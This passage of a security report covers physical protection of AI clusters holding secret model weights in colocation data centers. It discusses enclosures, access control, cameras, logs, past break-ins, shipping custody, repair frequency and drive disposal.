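A suite's solid walls stop neighbors from seeing or touching the equipment, but a thin plasterboard wall may be easier to break through than steel mesh. A tenant should ask what the walls are made of and whether they run from the concrete floor to the underside of the floor or roof above. If they stop at a suspended ceiling or a raised floor, the suite has the same gaps as a basic cage, hidden by tiles.

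Signs of entry are also easier to miss in a suite. A passing guard can see someone working at the racks in a cage, but not behind a suite's closed door. A hole above the ceiling tiles could go unnoticed for months. The tenant therefore needs to inspect the walls regularly itself, including the parts above the ceiling and below the floor.

A suite needs its own cool air supply and hot air exhaust, either from separate machinery or through ducts in the walls. It also needs its own sprinklers and detectors. These make it slower to build than a cage and harder to change later, so it suits a tenant that knows how much power it will need over several years.

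CoreSite notes that a suite is often larger than a cage and can contain many cages or private rooms. An assessor who hears that a cluster is "in a suite" should check that only one tenant uses the suite, because the cluster could be in a cage with other tenants next to it.

### A whole hall

A tenant that rents a whole hall has the walls of the room as its boundary, and other tenants have no reason to be inside. CPNI advises tenants to treat the edge of the area they control as their perimeter, and says that those who rent entire suites or halls are usually responsible for security there. The tenant controls the room but also takes on work that the operator would do in a shared hall, such as watching the aisles.

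The operator's technicians may still come in regularly if cooling units or electrical panels are inside the hall. CPNI recommends keeping such equipment outside so that fewer people need to enter. A tenant should check where this equipment is before signing, since moving it afterwards is expensive.

A hall's size makes small changes harder to find. A guard may notice a forced door at once but overlook an extra device among several hundred racks. *Data hall risks for owners* (2023), guidance for operators from NPSA, CPNI's successor, recommends regular inspection for tampering. It also covers whether operators will tell customers enough about unplanned outages to reveal suspicious patterns. For an AI tenant, an outage could hide the shutdown needed to fit a device to a server's memory. A tenant can also put a cage inside its own hall around the most sensitive machines, such as the storage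 that holds the model weights.

### What separation costs

Operators rarely publish prices, but the New York Stock Exchange has to list its fees. NYSE's *Connectivity Fee Schedule* (2026) charges $900 to $1,200 per kilowatt a month for dedicated cabinets, with lower rates for larger customers. A cage costs extra:

| Cabinets in the cage | Initial charge | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 14 | $5,000 | $2,700 |
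| 15 to 28 | $10,000 | $4,100 |
| 29 or more | $15,000 | $5,500 |

A tenant with ten 8 kW cabinets would pay $72,000 a month for the cabinets and $2,700 for the cage, which adds just under 4 percent. A cage also saves some money, because NYSE charges $75 for a security escort on each visit except when tenants visit their own cage. Caged tenants may also install their own equipment and cables, so fewer of the operator's technicians need to touch the servers.

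These prices are for space next to a stock exchange, where traders pay heavily for speed. Large AI sites are much cheaper per kilowatt. The cloud company CoreWeave signed two 15-year leases for 250 MW at Applied Digital's campus in Ellendale, North Dakota. Fierce Network's *CoreWeave leases 250 MW from Applied Digital's AI factory in North Dakota* reports expected revenue of about $7 billion from the leases. That works out at roughly $156 per kilowatt a month, though this rate may cover different services from the exchange prices. Even at this lower rate, NYSE's fee for its largest cages would add less than 2 percent to the monthly cost of 2 MW, which would be about $311,000.

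A cage therefore costs little compared with the power for the equipment inside it. Space can be a bigger constraint. Equinix measures a cage by the number of standard cabinets it could hold, including the aisles, and eight extra-wide cabinets may take up the space of ten. It may also be getting harder for tenants to negotiate special construction. Equinix (2026) reported record third-quarter bookings, up 35 percent from a year earlier, along with "strengthening pricing".

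### Placing a 2 MW cluster

SF Compute sells time on GPU clusters. Its *Colo Requirements* (2026), in effect since July, require a colocation building that hosts its machines to provide 2 MW of power and enough contiguous space for 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers. That allows about 15.6 kW per server, including power for networking and other equipment.

The number of racks a 2 MW cluster needs depends on the cooling. At 60 kW per rack, it needs about 33 racks with roughly four servers in each. At 30 kW, the lowest density SF Compute accepts for air cooling, it needs about 67 racks with two servers each. Liquid cooling allows up to about 240 kW per rack, which would fit the cluster into eight full racks and part of a ninth.

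Equinix allows about 20 square feet per cabinet, so 67 racks would take 1,340 square feet, 33 would take 660 and nine would take 180. But most buildings cannot supply the power and cooling those racks need in such a small area. CoreSite's cages range from 100 to 5,000 square feet and support up to 300 watts per square foot, so the largest can take 1.5 MW. At that density, SF Compute's cluster would need about 6,700 square feet, a third more than CoreSite's largest cage, and most of the floor would be empty. Tenants should therefore find out how much power and cooling each space can deliver before comparing how the spaces are enclosed.

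Fewer, denser racks are easier to protect. Nine racks could fit in a small room with solid walls, and a guard could check all of them in a few minutes. Dense racks are also heavy. SF Compute requires floors to bear at least 3,000 pounds per rack for NVIDIA GB300-class systems and 4,000 for the newer Vera Rubin class. Not every raised floor can carry that load, and racks that stand on concrete leave no space underneath for anyone to use.

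SF Compute requires a building to have badge readers, a mantrap, visitor logs and round-the-clock staffing, which it classes as "Core" security conditions. It classes a dedicated cage as "Nice-to-have", so it may accept a building without one.

The Core items mostly keep out strangers, not neighboring tenants' technicians. SF Compute also requires measures that prevent unauthorized access to hardware, but a cabinet lock might satisfy this. The company may rank the cage low because some of its clusters would have a room to themselves, where a cage adds less, or because suitable power is scarce and a cage is easy to add later.

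A cage should be a firm requirement for a cluster with secret weights in a shared hall, because it adds little to the cost. SF Compute's customers also have a reason to ask for one, since the models and data on the machines may be theirs.

### From 2 MW to 200 MW

The next table scales up SF Compute's figures and estimates floor area from CoreSite's 300 watts per square foot. Buildings designed for AI can support several times that density, so the areas are closer to an upper limit for a modern site.

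| Power | GPUs | Racks at 30 kW | Racks at 60 kW | Racks at 240 kW | Floor area (sq ft) | Likely enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MW | 1,024 | 67 | 33 | 8–9 | 6,700 | Large cage, suite or part of a hall |
| 20 MW | 10,240 | 667 | 333 | 83–84 | 67,000 | One or more whole halls |
| 200 MW | 102,400 | 6,667 | 3,333 | 833–834 | 670,000 | One or more whole buildings |

In an older building, a cluster can use all of a hall's power while much of the floor is still empty. A 2 MW cluster draws about as much power as 400 standard Equinix cabinets at 5 kVA each. If the hall's electrical system supports only that many cabinets, the operator has no power left to sell to other tenants. The cluster's tenant may then get a private hall for little more than the price of a cage, and should ask for exclusivity in writing.

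Deployments cover most of this range, although companies seldom say which kind of enclosure they use. Digital Realty groups its leases into those above and below one megawatt. In its *Earnings Call Transcript* for the third quarter of 2025, it attributed half of its bookings to AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Digital Realty (2026) reported record leasing below one megawatt and its largest ever lease to a hyperscale company.

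Equinix (2025) announced a 4.5 MW site for the AI chip company Groq inside its Sydney data center, enough for 75 racks at 60 kW. That is three times the limit of CoreSite's largest cage, so a suite or hall seems more likely, but Equinix does not specify. Groq promotes the service for running open-source models, so protecting secret weights is probably not the main concern in Sydney. Equinix (2025) says an earlier Groq installation in Europe was running in about a month, so such deployments can also be quick.

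The closest match for the 20 MW row is a CoreWeave cluster in Barcelona. Baxtel's industry directory entry *CoreWeave* lists a first phase of 10,224 NVIDIA H200 GPUs in a building run by Merlin Edged. These would need 20 MW at SF Compute's ratio, but they probably need less because the H200 is an older chip that uses less power.

Above that size, a single customer tends to take the whole site. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) reports that CoreWeave had taken over all 65 MW of a former cryptocurrency mine in North Carolina by May 2026. According to Epoch AI, the first building at Ellendale is 100 MW and was completed in November 2025, and CoreWeave's total there is 400 MW across three buildings. A 200 MW cluster would fill two buildings the size of the first.

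A data center with only one tenant can still involve several companies. At Marble, Core Scientific converted the building, CoreWeave owns the chips, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may be the user. If so, OpenAI controls neither the building nor the servers that hold its model weights.

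## Controlling who enters the enclosure

Most people who reach a tenant's servers come through the door with a valid card or key. The tenant therefore has to decide who can open the door, how it will find out when someone does, and which records it can check for itself. Operators often offer stronger controls than their standard ones, but tenants usually have to ask for them and pay extra.

### The access list

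At CoreSite, the tenant's administrator must authorize each person in an online portal at least 48 hours before a visit. Under CoreSite's *Access Policies & Rules*, short-term access lasts at most 90 days, but long-term access lasts until someone removes the person from the list.

Access lists go out of date because the operator can't know that a tenant has dismissed an engineer or changed repair companies unless the tenant reports it. EdgeCore, another operator, requires tenants to report these changes. CoreSite strongly recommends that administrators review their lists every quarter. At its own data centers, Microsoft reviews its lists quarterly and checks keys and badges daily.

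Some operators also switch off unused badges. CoreSite does this after 90 days, while QTS's *Data Center Rules and Regulations* allow 180. This blocks people who have stopped coming, but not a former contractor who still visits every month. CoreSite's guards will reactivate a badge after confirming that the person is still authorized. If they check the tenant's list and nobody has updated it, a former contractor whose badge was switched off can get back in.

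Guests are another weak point. Equinix gives a registered contact's guest a name badge that opens no doors, so the contact has to bring the guest in. Someone visiting to do work needs a ticket issued in the same name as their identity document. A tenant with secret model weights should require a ticket for everyone and not let its staff bring unregistered guests. QTS sells two kinds of escort. One takes the visitor to the tenant's space and leaves, while the other stays and can see what the visitor does there.

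The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends giving each person the least access their work requires. The list of people allowed into an AI cluster's enclosure can be very short, because most engineers who run the cluster work remotely and never need to touch a server.

### The reader and the lock

A mechanical key works for anyone who holds it, and its use leaves no record. A card reader records which card opened the door, but not who was holding it. CoreSite and EdgeCore both forbid lending badges, but a card reader cannot enforce that rule. Requiring a PIN as well as the card protects against a stolen card, but a colleague who lends the card can also share the PIN. A biometric reader checks a hand or fingerprint, which is much harder to share.

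Security Magazine treats a key as the minimum for a cage or cabinet and recommends a PIN plus biometrics for higher security. Equinix's first data centers had biometric hand readers on every cage. Security Magazine's *From Bailing Wire to Biometrics* (2005) explains that the designers wanted every tenant in an area to meet the strictest tenant's standard, because a tenant with weaker security would put its neighbors at risk. Tenants can no longer assume that a cage will have a biometric reader. Equinix may fit only a card reader, and HPE's *Service Description* for colocation lists a cage card reader as an option.

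A tenant that does not want to depend entirely on the operator's system can add its own reader. At Equinix, this reader may either just record who passes or work together with Equinix's reader, but it may not open the door independently or override Equinix's system. The tenant must also give Equinix two cards for Equinix's sole use, and Equinix's technicians make any connection to the door hardware.

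With the two cards, Equinix's staff can still enter without asking the tenant. The second reader is useful because it creates a record that Equinix does not control. That record would show that someone used an Equinix card, but not which employee, so the tenant should ask Equinix to log who takes each card and when.

A tenant can also ask Equinix to remove its devices and install the tenant's system instead. The tenant then becomes responsible for all access to the cage and for the consequences of any delay. If water leaks onto the racks while a technician waits to be let in, the tenant may be responsible for the damage. Equinix keeps its right of emergency entry, so the tenant still does not have sole control of the door.

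For most clusters with secret weights, it is better to leave the cage door on Equinix's access system and put the tenant's own system on the cabinets inside. Equinix allows this with approval. Someone who misuses Equinix's system to open the cage then still faces locks that Equinix does not run. The tenant should ask whether Equinix's right of emergency entry extends to those cabinets and, if so, how Equinix would open them.

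Extra readers can be awkward to install. In *Securing Data Centers*, Dunton (2025) describes shared sites where operators need "reader farms", or groups of readers, because the tenants' systems are incompatible. Dunton also reports that physical security often gets 5 percent or less of a data center's construction budget. A tenant should therefore settle its requirements before the operator builds the cage.

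### Why Equinix restricts biometric readers

Equinix does not allow a tenant's biometric reader alongside Equinix's own door system, and cites privacy law as the reason. Equinix's technicians also enter the cage, so a tenant's reader could collect their fingerprints or hand scans. According to Equinix's *Can I deploy my own CCTV security equipment or biometric reader*, this would make the tenant a "data controller", an organization legally responsible for how it handles and protects personal data.

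A tenant that wants its own biometric reader or cameras must complete a compliance form before installing them. The ban applies to readers used alongside Equinix's system, so the form probably matters most to tenants that replace the system entirely.

The concern is reasonable, because people cannot change their fingerprints after a leak. But Equinix's *Privacy Statement* says the company may collect photographs and hand scans from visitors, who include the tenants' staff. The operator can therefore use biometrics to identify the tenant's people, while the tenant may have only a card number for the operator's people. A camera at the door can help the tenant identify who entered.

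### Two-person rules and exit readers

Equinix offers a two-person rule for private spaces by custom order. The door opens only after two people with access present their credentials within a set time. This makes it harder for a dishonest or coerced person to work on a server alone.

The two-person rule works best with biometric readers, because one person can carry two cards. It applies only when the door opens, so the second person can leave once the first is inside. Two of the operator's technicians might also satisfy it with no one from the tenant present. A tenant that wants one of its own people at every visit has to ask for that specifically. It must then send someone for every repair, which is expensive if its staff work in another city.

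An exit reader records when people leave. Equinix offers two kinds, also by custom order. A "procedural" reader keeps a record but does not control the lock, so people can walk out without using it. A "functional" reader keeps the door locked until someone presents a credential. It needs an emergency release and a link to the fire alarm so nobody gets trapped.

Exit readers help catch people who follow someone else through the door. CoreSite may revoke access for both the follower and the person followed, and QTS treats following as grounds for immediate exclusion. EdgeCore requires everyone in a group to use their own badge. EdgeConneX texts some visitors a mantrap code that works for only 60 seconds. But mantraps are usually at the entrance to the building or floor, and an ordinary cage door can admit several people at once.

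Someone who follows a colleague into a cage leaves no entry record. If the cage has a working exit reader, that person must either scan out, which records an exit without an entry, or follow someone out too. The mismatch is useful only if the system or a person checks for it. Entry and exit times also show how long a visit lasted, but a short visit can still be harmful, because an attacker needs only minutes to install some of the devices that defeat memory encryption.

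### Cameras

Equinix's default camera faces the cage door from inside. It shows who came in and what they carried, but probably not which server they opened. Equinix will add cameras covering every row, selected rows or particular cabinets as a custom order. A cluster with secret weights needs cameras on both the front and the back of each row, because a technician can reach parts of a server from either side.

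Camera placement matters as much as the number of cameras. Dunton describes operators who expected cameras mounted 18 feet up to recognize faces. Before accepting a cage, the tenant should have someone walk in and open a cabinet, then check whether the recording shows the person's face and hands.

The default camera also lets the operator see into the cage. A tenant that objects can pay to have the camera moved outside the cage, but the operator then no longer records the inside. Equinix must approve a tenant's own cameras, which cannot pan, tilt, zoom or record sound. EdgeCore also requires tenants to get permission for video.

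A tenant's own camera is most useful if it sends its recordings to another site. The operator's staff can still cover or unplug the camera, but they cannot erase the footage it has already sent, and the interruption alerts the tenant. The tenant can also decide how long to keep the footage, within the limits of privacy law. Digital Realty's 90-day minimum retention period, for example, is too short if the tenant finds a planted device six months later.

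### Alarms and logs

Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report*, an audit of its security controls, describes how alarms worked at 18 of its German sites in 2023. Each suite had a badge reader, a biometric reader or both. The door system alerted guards if someone left a door open too long or used a master key to bypass a reader. Guards then investigated and recorded the outcome. Digital Realty reserved master keys for emergencies and for its security, engineering and site management staff.

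The auditors watched guards at work at every site, inspected badge records and found no exceptions. This is good evidence that guards monitored the doors, but it provides little evidence of whether they would question someone with a valid badge, because such a person sets off no alarm.

These alarms go to the operator's guards, so a tenant may not hear about one until later, if at all. The tenant can ask the operator to notify it whenever someone opens its enclosure with a master key. With the operator's approval, it could also fit its cabinet doors with sensors that alert its own security team. These alerts are much more useful if someone can immediately check a camera and phone the site, even at night.

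Tenants' access to door records varies by provider. CoreSite's portal shows tenants when people entered their space. It won't show them the records for a whole computer room unless they rent all of it, so a tenant in a shared room cannot see which neighbors were nearby. According to Digital Realty's audit report, customers receive access logs or video only if an investigation requires them. But the report mentions a custom reporting package, agreed before a customer moves in, that can include access events. A tenant that wants regular logs should therefore ask for them before signing.

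A log that only the operator holds is weak evidence against the operator's staff, who may be able to alter it. The tenant's own reader, sensors or cameras provide a second record. If they show someone entering and the operator's log does not, the cause is either a fault or a falsified log.

The tenant should also check that every logged entry to the enclosure matches a work ticket, and look for entries around the time of any unexplained server restart. If the operator keeps video for 90 days, a tenant who reviews the logs monthly has about two months to request footage of anything suspicious. With yearly reviews, most of the footage would already be deleted.

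### Cabinets in shared rows

A tenant with a single cabinet has far fewer choices. The table compares what Equinix offers for a private cage and for a cabinet among other tenants' racks.

| Control | Private cage | Cabinet in a shared row |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Card or biometric reader | Combination lock; card and PIN by custom order |
| Tenant's own access system | With approval | Not allowed |
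| Two-person rule and exit readers | By custom order | Not available |
| Equinix's cameras | One inside, facing the door; more by custom order | Entrances and aisles; one inside the cabinet by custom order |
| Tenant's own cameras | With approval | With approval, inside the cabinet only |

A combination lock is a poor choice for a cluster with secret weights, because it cannot distinguish between the people who know the code. The card and PIN system at least records which card opened the cabinet, but Equinix manages it and does not offer it with Secure Cabinet Express.

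The optional camera points straight down from the top of the cabinet and records anyone who opens the door. It takes up four rack units (the standard slots for equipment), which may be half the height of a large GPU server. The camera is probably worth the space for a tenant that has to use a shared row, because it can show what someone did after opening the cabinet.

### Break-ins at data centers

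Thieves have sometimes avoided the door system altogether. The table lists several well-known cases.

| Date | Site | What happened | Reported loss | Shared with other companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | C I Host, Chicago | Intruders cut through a wall | No separate figure | Yes |
| September 2006 | C I Host, Chicago | An armed intruder tied up an employee | No separate figure | Yes |
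| October 2007 | C I Host, Chicago | Masked men cut through a wall and attacked the night manager | At least 20 servers | Yes |
| December 2007 | Verizon, London | Men posing as police tied up staff | Computer equipment | Probably |
| February 2011 | Vodafone, Basingstoke | Burglars took network equipment | Equipment and a service outage | Apparently not |
| December 2017 to January 2018 | Data centers in Iceland | Four burglaries | Almost $2 million of computers | Unclear |

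The C I Host cases are the most relevant to colocation. Goodin (2007), in *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)*, used police reports and customers' accounts to count at least four break-ins since August 2005. The company advertised cameras, card readers, biometrics and a mantrap, but none of these stopped intruders who came through the wall. The hole made in 2005 opened onto a third-floor hallway. Botelho (2007), in *Colocation providers reflect on robbery at CI Host*, notes that the company had promised customers "secured shared" colocation.

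Thibodeau (2008) reports in *Data center robbery leads to new thinking on security* that the intruders in the October 2007 robbery held the only IT worker on duty for two hours. A two-person rule on each cage might have helped, because the worker could not have opened the door with a single card. It would not have helped if the worker could also reach a master key.

Miller (2007), in *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion*, puts the loss at $15,000, but Goodin attributes that amount to one customer. Miner's (2007) estimate of about 20 servers worth tens of thousands of dollars is more plausible. Some former customers told Goodin that they had lost sensitive data and hundreds of thousands of dollars in hardware over the series of break-ins.

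Customers who lost equipment in the October robbery said C I Host took several days to admit it, and several said support staff had blamed a faulty router. The company later offered replacement servers and said the thieves probably knew the building and its operations. Its chief executive told ITBusiness.ca that the robbery had changed his view of data center security (*Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead*). The false explanation may be the most important detail for tenants, who should check their own cameras and door records before accepting a network fault as the reason for an outage.

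The other cases involved different weaknesses. The men at Verizon's London site relied on staff trusting a police uniform, so a better lock would not have stopped them. The Vodafone theft, which HostDime lists among data center robberies, disrupted the company's mobile network. In Iceland, thieves took computers used to mine cryptocurrency, and police arrested eleven people, including a security guard (Fortune, 2018). Police delayed going public to protect their investigation, so other operators may not have known to look out for the same gang.

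### Thefts of AI hardware

AI servers are worth far more than the machines C I Host lost. Twenty current eight-GPU servers would probably cost several million dollars. Yet no public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe thieves taking AI servers from inside a running data center. The documented thefts mostly involve hardware being shipped to a data center.

*Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment* (Lilly, 2026) describes how thieves in California hijacked a shipment using a truck disguised as a food delivery vehicle. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an estimate that more than $100 million in AI data center components has been stolen since June 2026. For cargo theft of all kinds, incidents fell from 3,854 in 2024 to 3,594 in 2025, but the average loss rose from about $200,000 to nearly $275,000 (Fortune,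 2026), which would put total losses up by more than a quarter.

Thieves may prefer trucks because the equipment is already packed and fewer people guard it. If so, the lack of reported thefts from data centers is some evidence that guards and locked doors deter people who want hardware to sell. It could also mean that operators and tenants keep such thefts quiet, as C I Host tried to do.

These cases don't show how often someone copies data or model weights without removing equipment. The victims knew about the thefts because equipment was missing, a service had failed or someone had attacked their staff. A technician who installs a device during an approved visit would leave none of these signs, except perhaps a brief restart. A tenant therefore cannot treat a building's clean record as evidence that nobody has copied anything there. The tenant's own entry records and server inspections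 are better evidence, though they can also miss a careful insider.

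## Moving and repairing hardware through shared docks and corridors

When a new server arrives at a colocation building, it spends its first hours or days outside the tenant's enclosure, on a dock and in a storeroom, and then crosses corridors that other tenants use. After a fault, some of its parts leave by the same route. The enclosure's locks don't protect hardware on this route, so the tenant depends on seals, serial numbers and people who stay with the equipment.

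| Stop | Who has custody | Who else may be present | What could go wrong | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Manufacturer or supplier | Nobody, but the operator's staff can see the order | Someone learns what will arrive and when | Probably nothing |
| Dock | Carrier, then whoever signs | Other tenants' drivers and staff | Theft; a damaged or opened box | Tracking number, package count, photographs |
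| Storage | Operator | Warehouse staff | A swapped part or planted device | Numbered seals |
| Unpacking and testing | Tenant or remote hands | Tenants on the same floor | Theft, a swapped part, photographs | Serial numbers and firmware checks |
| Corridor | Tenant or remote hands | Other tenants and contractors | Theft, photographs | The operator's cameras |
| Installation and repair | Tenant or remote hands | In a shared row, neighbors | A planted device or stolen drive | Door records, video, internal inspection |
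| Return to the maker | Operator, then carrier | Warehouse staff and drivers | A drive leaves with data on it | Serial numbers on the outbound order |
| Destruction | Disposal contractor | The contractor's staff | A drive goes missing before shredding | The certificate, weeks later |

### From the truck to the storeroom

Equinix's *Inbound Shipments to an IBX* tells tenants to book a delivery at least 24 hours ahead and give the carrier, tracking number and number of boxes. Digital Realty's shipment ticket is similar but has no field for serial numbers, so the tenant should get those directly from the manufacturer and keep its own list.

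Equinix also asks tenants to label each box with the company's name and a code for its space that includes the building, floor and cage number. Equinix does not otherwise disclose where a customer's cage is, but anyone who walks past the pallet can read the label. A tenant that wants to stay anonymous can ask whether the order number alone is enough.

Shipments without a booking may still get in. Equinix accepts up to five packages weighing no more than 60 pounds in total if the tenant files an order within five days. A replacement drive or memory module is well within that limit, so the tenant should tell everyone who works on its servers never to install a part it did not order.

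Equinix does not let its staff unload trucks at the dock, so the driver does it. According to Steadfast's *Colocation Policies*, building security or dock agents often sign for shipments, so the first person to take custody may not work for the colocation operator. Equinix accepts and photographs visibly damaged boxes, but takes no responsibility for equipment that goes missing in shipping. The tenant should assume that someone may have opened a damaged box.

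Equinix keeps deliveries in a secured storage area for up to five business days. After ten days, it unpacks any uncollected delivery and takes it to the tenant's cage for a fee. If a tenant is late, technicians may therefore break the seals and enter the cage without being asked. Telehouse (2023) asks tenants at its London Docklands campus to collect deliveries within seven days and may dispose of them after 30. It gives every delivery a reference number and checks government-issued identification at pickup. Under its *Recycling Notice and Acknowledgement Policy*, Switch may dispose of abandoned equipment within 15 days without further notice. Because operators may open or dispose of uncollected equipment, their storerooms are a poor place to keep spare servers.

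When racks arrive with servers already installed, the carrier's crew goes much further inside. Expedient's *Equipment Removal, Shipping, Receiving and Storage Policy* (2014), last updated in 2025, requires the shipping company to unpack a loaded cabinet and move it to its place on the floor. Expedient's staff escort the crew through the secure doors. Expedient recommends that someone from the tenant attend, and for an AI rack the tenant should always send someone.

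Weight can also determine the route. Telehouse's goods lifts carry between 2,000 and 10,000 kg, depending on the building. A 4,000-pound AI rack weighs about 1,800 kg, which leaves only about 200 kg for a crate and trolley in the smallest lifts. If the combined load is too heavy, the crew may have to remove servers from the rack in a shared area.

### Unpacking and checking a server before first use

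Fire rules require tenants to unpack hardware before it reaches their enclosure. Equinix bans cardboard from the colocation area, so tenants unpack in a shared room and wheel the bare server to their cage. In Telehouse's North Two building, any tenant with space on a floor can use that floor's unpacking room at any hour, but Telehouse warns them not to leave valuables there unsupervised. One of the tenant's own staff should stay with the server from the storeroom until it is locked in the enclosure.

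Covering the trolley stops neighbors from seeing what the tenant has bought. Telehouse bans photography across its campus, but EdgeConneX lets visitors photograph their own equipment, so anyone using a phone to take pictures in a shared room can plausibly claim to be doing that.

Before opening a box, the tenant should compare the numbers on its seals with a list that the sender supplied separately. A tenant that uses Equinix's order form to request a scan of the packing list also authorizes Equinix to open the box if the list is inside, which undermines this check. Having the manufacturer email the list is safer.

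The serial number on the case identifies the server but not the parts inside, so the tenant should also check the serial numbers on the drives, memory modules and GPUs. It should then start the server on a network not connected to the cluster, compare its firmware with the manufacturer's current versions and request attestation reports from the processors and GPUs. These tests can miss a device that only reads signals on the wiring, so someone also has to open the case and compare the inside with photographs of a server the tenant trusts.

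The list of approved processors for the tenant's key service should come from the manufacturer or from a site the tenant controls. If the tenant first records the processors' identities inside the colocation building, it could approve a machine that someone swapped on the way.

The enclosure is a good place for these checks once the packaging is gone. For a large delivery, a tenant may need a separate staging room. Equinix's *Colocation Products and Services* mentions Flex Space, which tenants can rent for offices or storage. Tenants should ask who else has a key to that space, as they would for a cage.

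### How often an AI cluster needs repairs

The best-known failure rate comes from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model, which reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate, a 1,024-GPU cluster would have about 26 in the same period, or one every two days. This assumes that interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, that Meta used all 16,384 throughout, and that the smaller cluster's hardware is equally reliable and equally heavily used.

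Newer data is similar, but with a wider range. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, including some cases of slow performance. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's experience with two larger clusters.

| Cluster | Reported rate | Scaled to 1,024 GPUs | Per 30 days |
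|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 GPUs (Llama 3) | 419 in 54 days | One every 2.1 days | 15 |
| 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | One every 1.6 days | 19 |
| About 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | One every 3.4 days | 9 |
| About 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | One every 1.2 days | 25 |

The third row assumes eight GPUs per server. If Meta's servers held fewer, the scaled rate would be higher, which might explain part of the gap between the last two rows.

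Most interruptions do not require a site visit. Of Lablup's 17 failures, ten came with an error code from the GPU's driver. According to NVIDIA's guidance for those codes, two needed only a software restart, six needed a GPU reset and two needed a server reboot. A tenant can usually do all of these remotely, and has to send someone only if the fault returns. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78 percent of interruptions on the 32,000-GPU cluster to hardware, but some of those, such as a growing number of drive failures caused by a firmware bug, also had remote fixes.

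Estimates of how many failures need more than a restart vary widely. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, cites two studies. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, while in a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training software could resolve 73 percent. Applying these shares to the table leaves 2 to 19 failures a month that need a reset, a repair or a replacement. Resets are usually remote, so fewer failures should require a visit.

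*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many failures needed vendor repair. If those are percentages of servers, a cluster of 128 servers would have three to six failures a month. If they are percentages of GPUs, the cluster would have 20 to 51, which is more than most of the training records show for all types of failure combined. The first reading is more plausible and suggests planning for about one repair visit a week. A cluster ten times larger would need one or two repairs a day, so technicians would be inside almost constantly.

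Failures are likely to be more frequent in a cluster's first months. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes high failure rates early in the life of a cluster with thousands of GPUs, and reports that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job. Replacing the worst machines early would save many repair visits.

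Spare servers also make visits less urgent. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 working servers. At that ratio, a 128-server cluster would have six, enough to cover roughly a month or more of failures. The tenant could then leave broken machines switched off and send its own engineer every week or two. Without spares, it might have to accept whichever technician is on shift.

### Remote hands

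Remote hands technicians can replace parts inside a tenant's servers. Equinix's *About Smart Hands* lists replacing drives and memory, and CoreSite (2026) also offers to swap network cards. Telehouse includes simple replacements in its annual fee and charges by the hour for replacing parts that require shutting down the server. Telehouse and Equinix describe these technicians as their own, but Shah and Feldman argue that short-term local contractors often do maintenance in shared data centers. A tenant should ask who employs the technicians and how that employer screens them.

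Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order* describes how a tenant raises a ticket:

1. Someone with ordering permission signs in to the customer portal and chooses a type of work.
2. They select the building and cage. In a shared cage, they must also select the cabinet.
3. They describe the work, attach any instructions and choose whether the technician should call before starting and after finishing.
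4. They can turn on messaging with the technician and, at some sites, request a video call.
5. They choose a time and name a technical contact, then submit the order.

The cheapest scheduling option lets the technician come at any time before a chosen date. A tenant with secret model weights should pay for a fixed time, so that someone can watch the cameras. But Equinix's *Smart Hands FAQs* say that trouble tickets, which cover service interruptions, take priority over all other requests. An outage can therefore bring a technician to the cage at short notice, when the tenant's engineers are busy and less likely to watch closely.

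Good instructions are specific. In one order to Equinix, Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, gave the delivery's ticket number and identified each device and port where the technician should replace a network connector. It also asked Equinix to discard some of the old connectors. This is reasonable because connectors store no user data, but a tenant that gave the same instruction for a drive would lose control of it.

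The ticket is weak evidence of what happened. Digital Realty's *RemoteHandsTickets-v1 1.0.0* lists every field in its tickets, including who created the ticket and when it was opened and closed. No field names the technician or records the serial numbers of parts. The tenant should ask for both in its instructions, along with photographs before and after the work. It can then compare the ticket with the door record, the video and the server's log of when it shut down. As an extra check, the tenant can buy equipment audits and security escorts for visitors from Equinix, though in both cases the operator is checking work in its own building.

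None of these records can rule out a device hidden inside the server. Who should do a job therefore depends on how much of the machine it exposes:

| Job | Who should do it if the cluster holds secret weights |
|---|---|
| Checking lights, restarting a server, replacing an external cable | Remote hands |
| Replacing a drive | The tenant's staff, or remote hands on live video, with the old drive left in the enclosure |
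| Replacing memory, a GPU or a motherboard | The tenant's staff, or the manufacturer's engineer with the tenant's staff watching |
| Working at the server's keyboard | The tenant, over its own management network |

Work on a server's memory or at its keyboard needs the most care, because some inexpensive attacks on memory encryption require both opening the case and controlling the server's software.

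### Returning parts and destroying drives

When a part fails under warranty, the manufacturer usually sends a replacement and wants the old part back. Equinix's *Return Material Authorizations (RMA)* describes a single form that covers delivery, replacement and return. The new part stays in the intake area until a technician installs it, and the old part leaves in the same box. This is convenient, but the tenant may never see either part. A tenant with secret model weights should negotiate the right to keep failed drives and exclude them from this process.

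Equinix's *Outbound Shipments from an IBX* says the company tracks everything that leaves through the lobby, but only items worth more than $1,000 that leave through the dock. Many drives cost less than that, even if the data on them is worth far more than the server. Equinix may also record the serial numbers of more valuable equipment, and it tells tenants not to seal boxes before this check. Expedient checks the serial numbers of all equipment leaving through the lobby or the dock.

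Equinix also offers a disposal service, *Smart Hands Responsible Electronics Disposal (SHRED)*. The tenant wipes its drives and lists their serial numbers. Technicians check the equipment against the list, and trucks with tamper-proof seals take it to a plant that shreds the drives. A contractor may refurbish and resell the rest of the equipment, so the tenant should erase any passwords stored on motherboards before handing it over.

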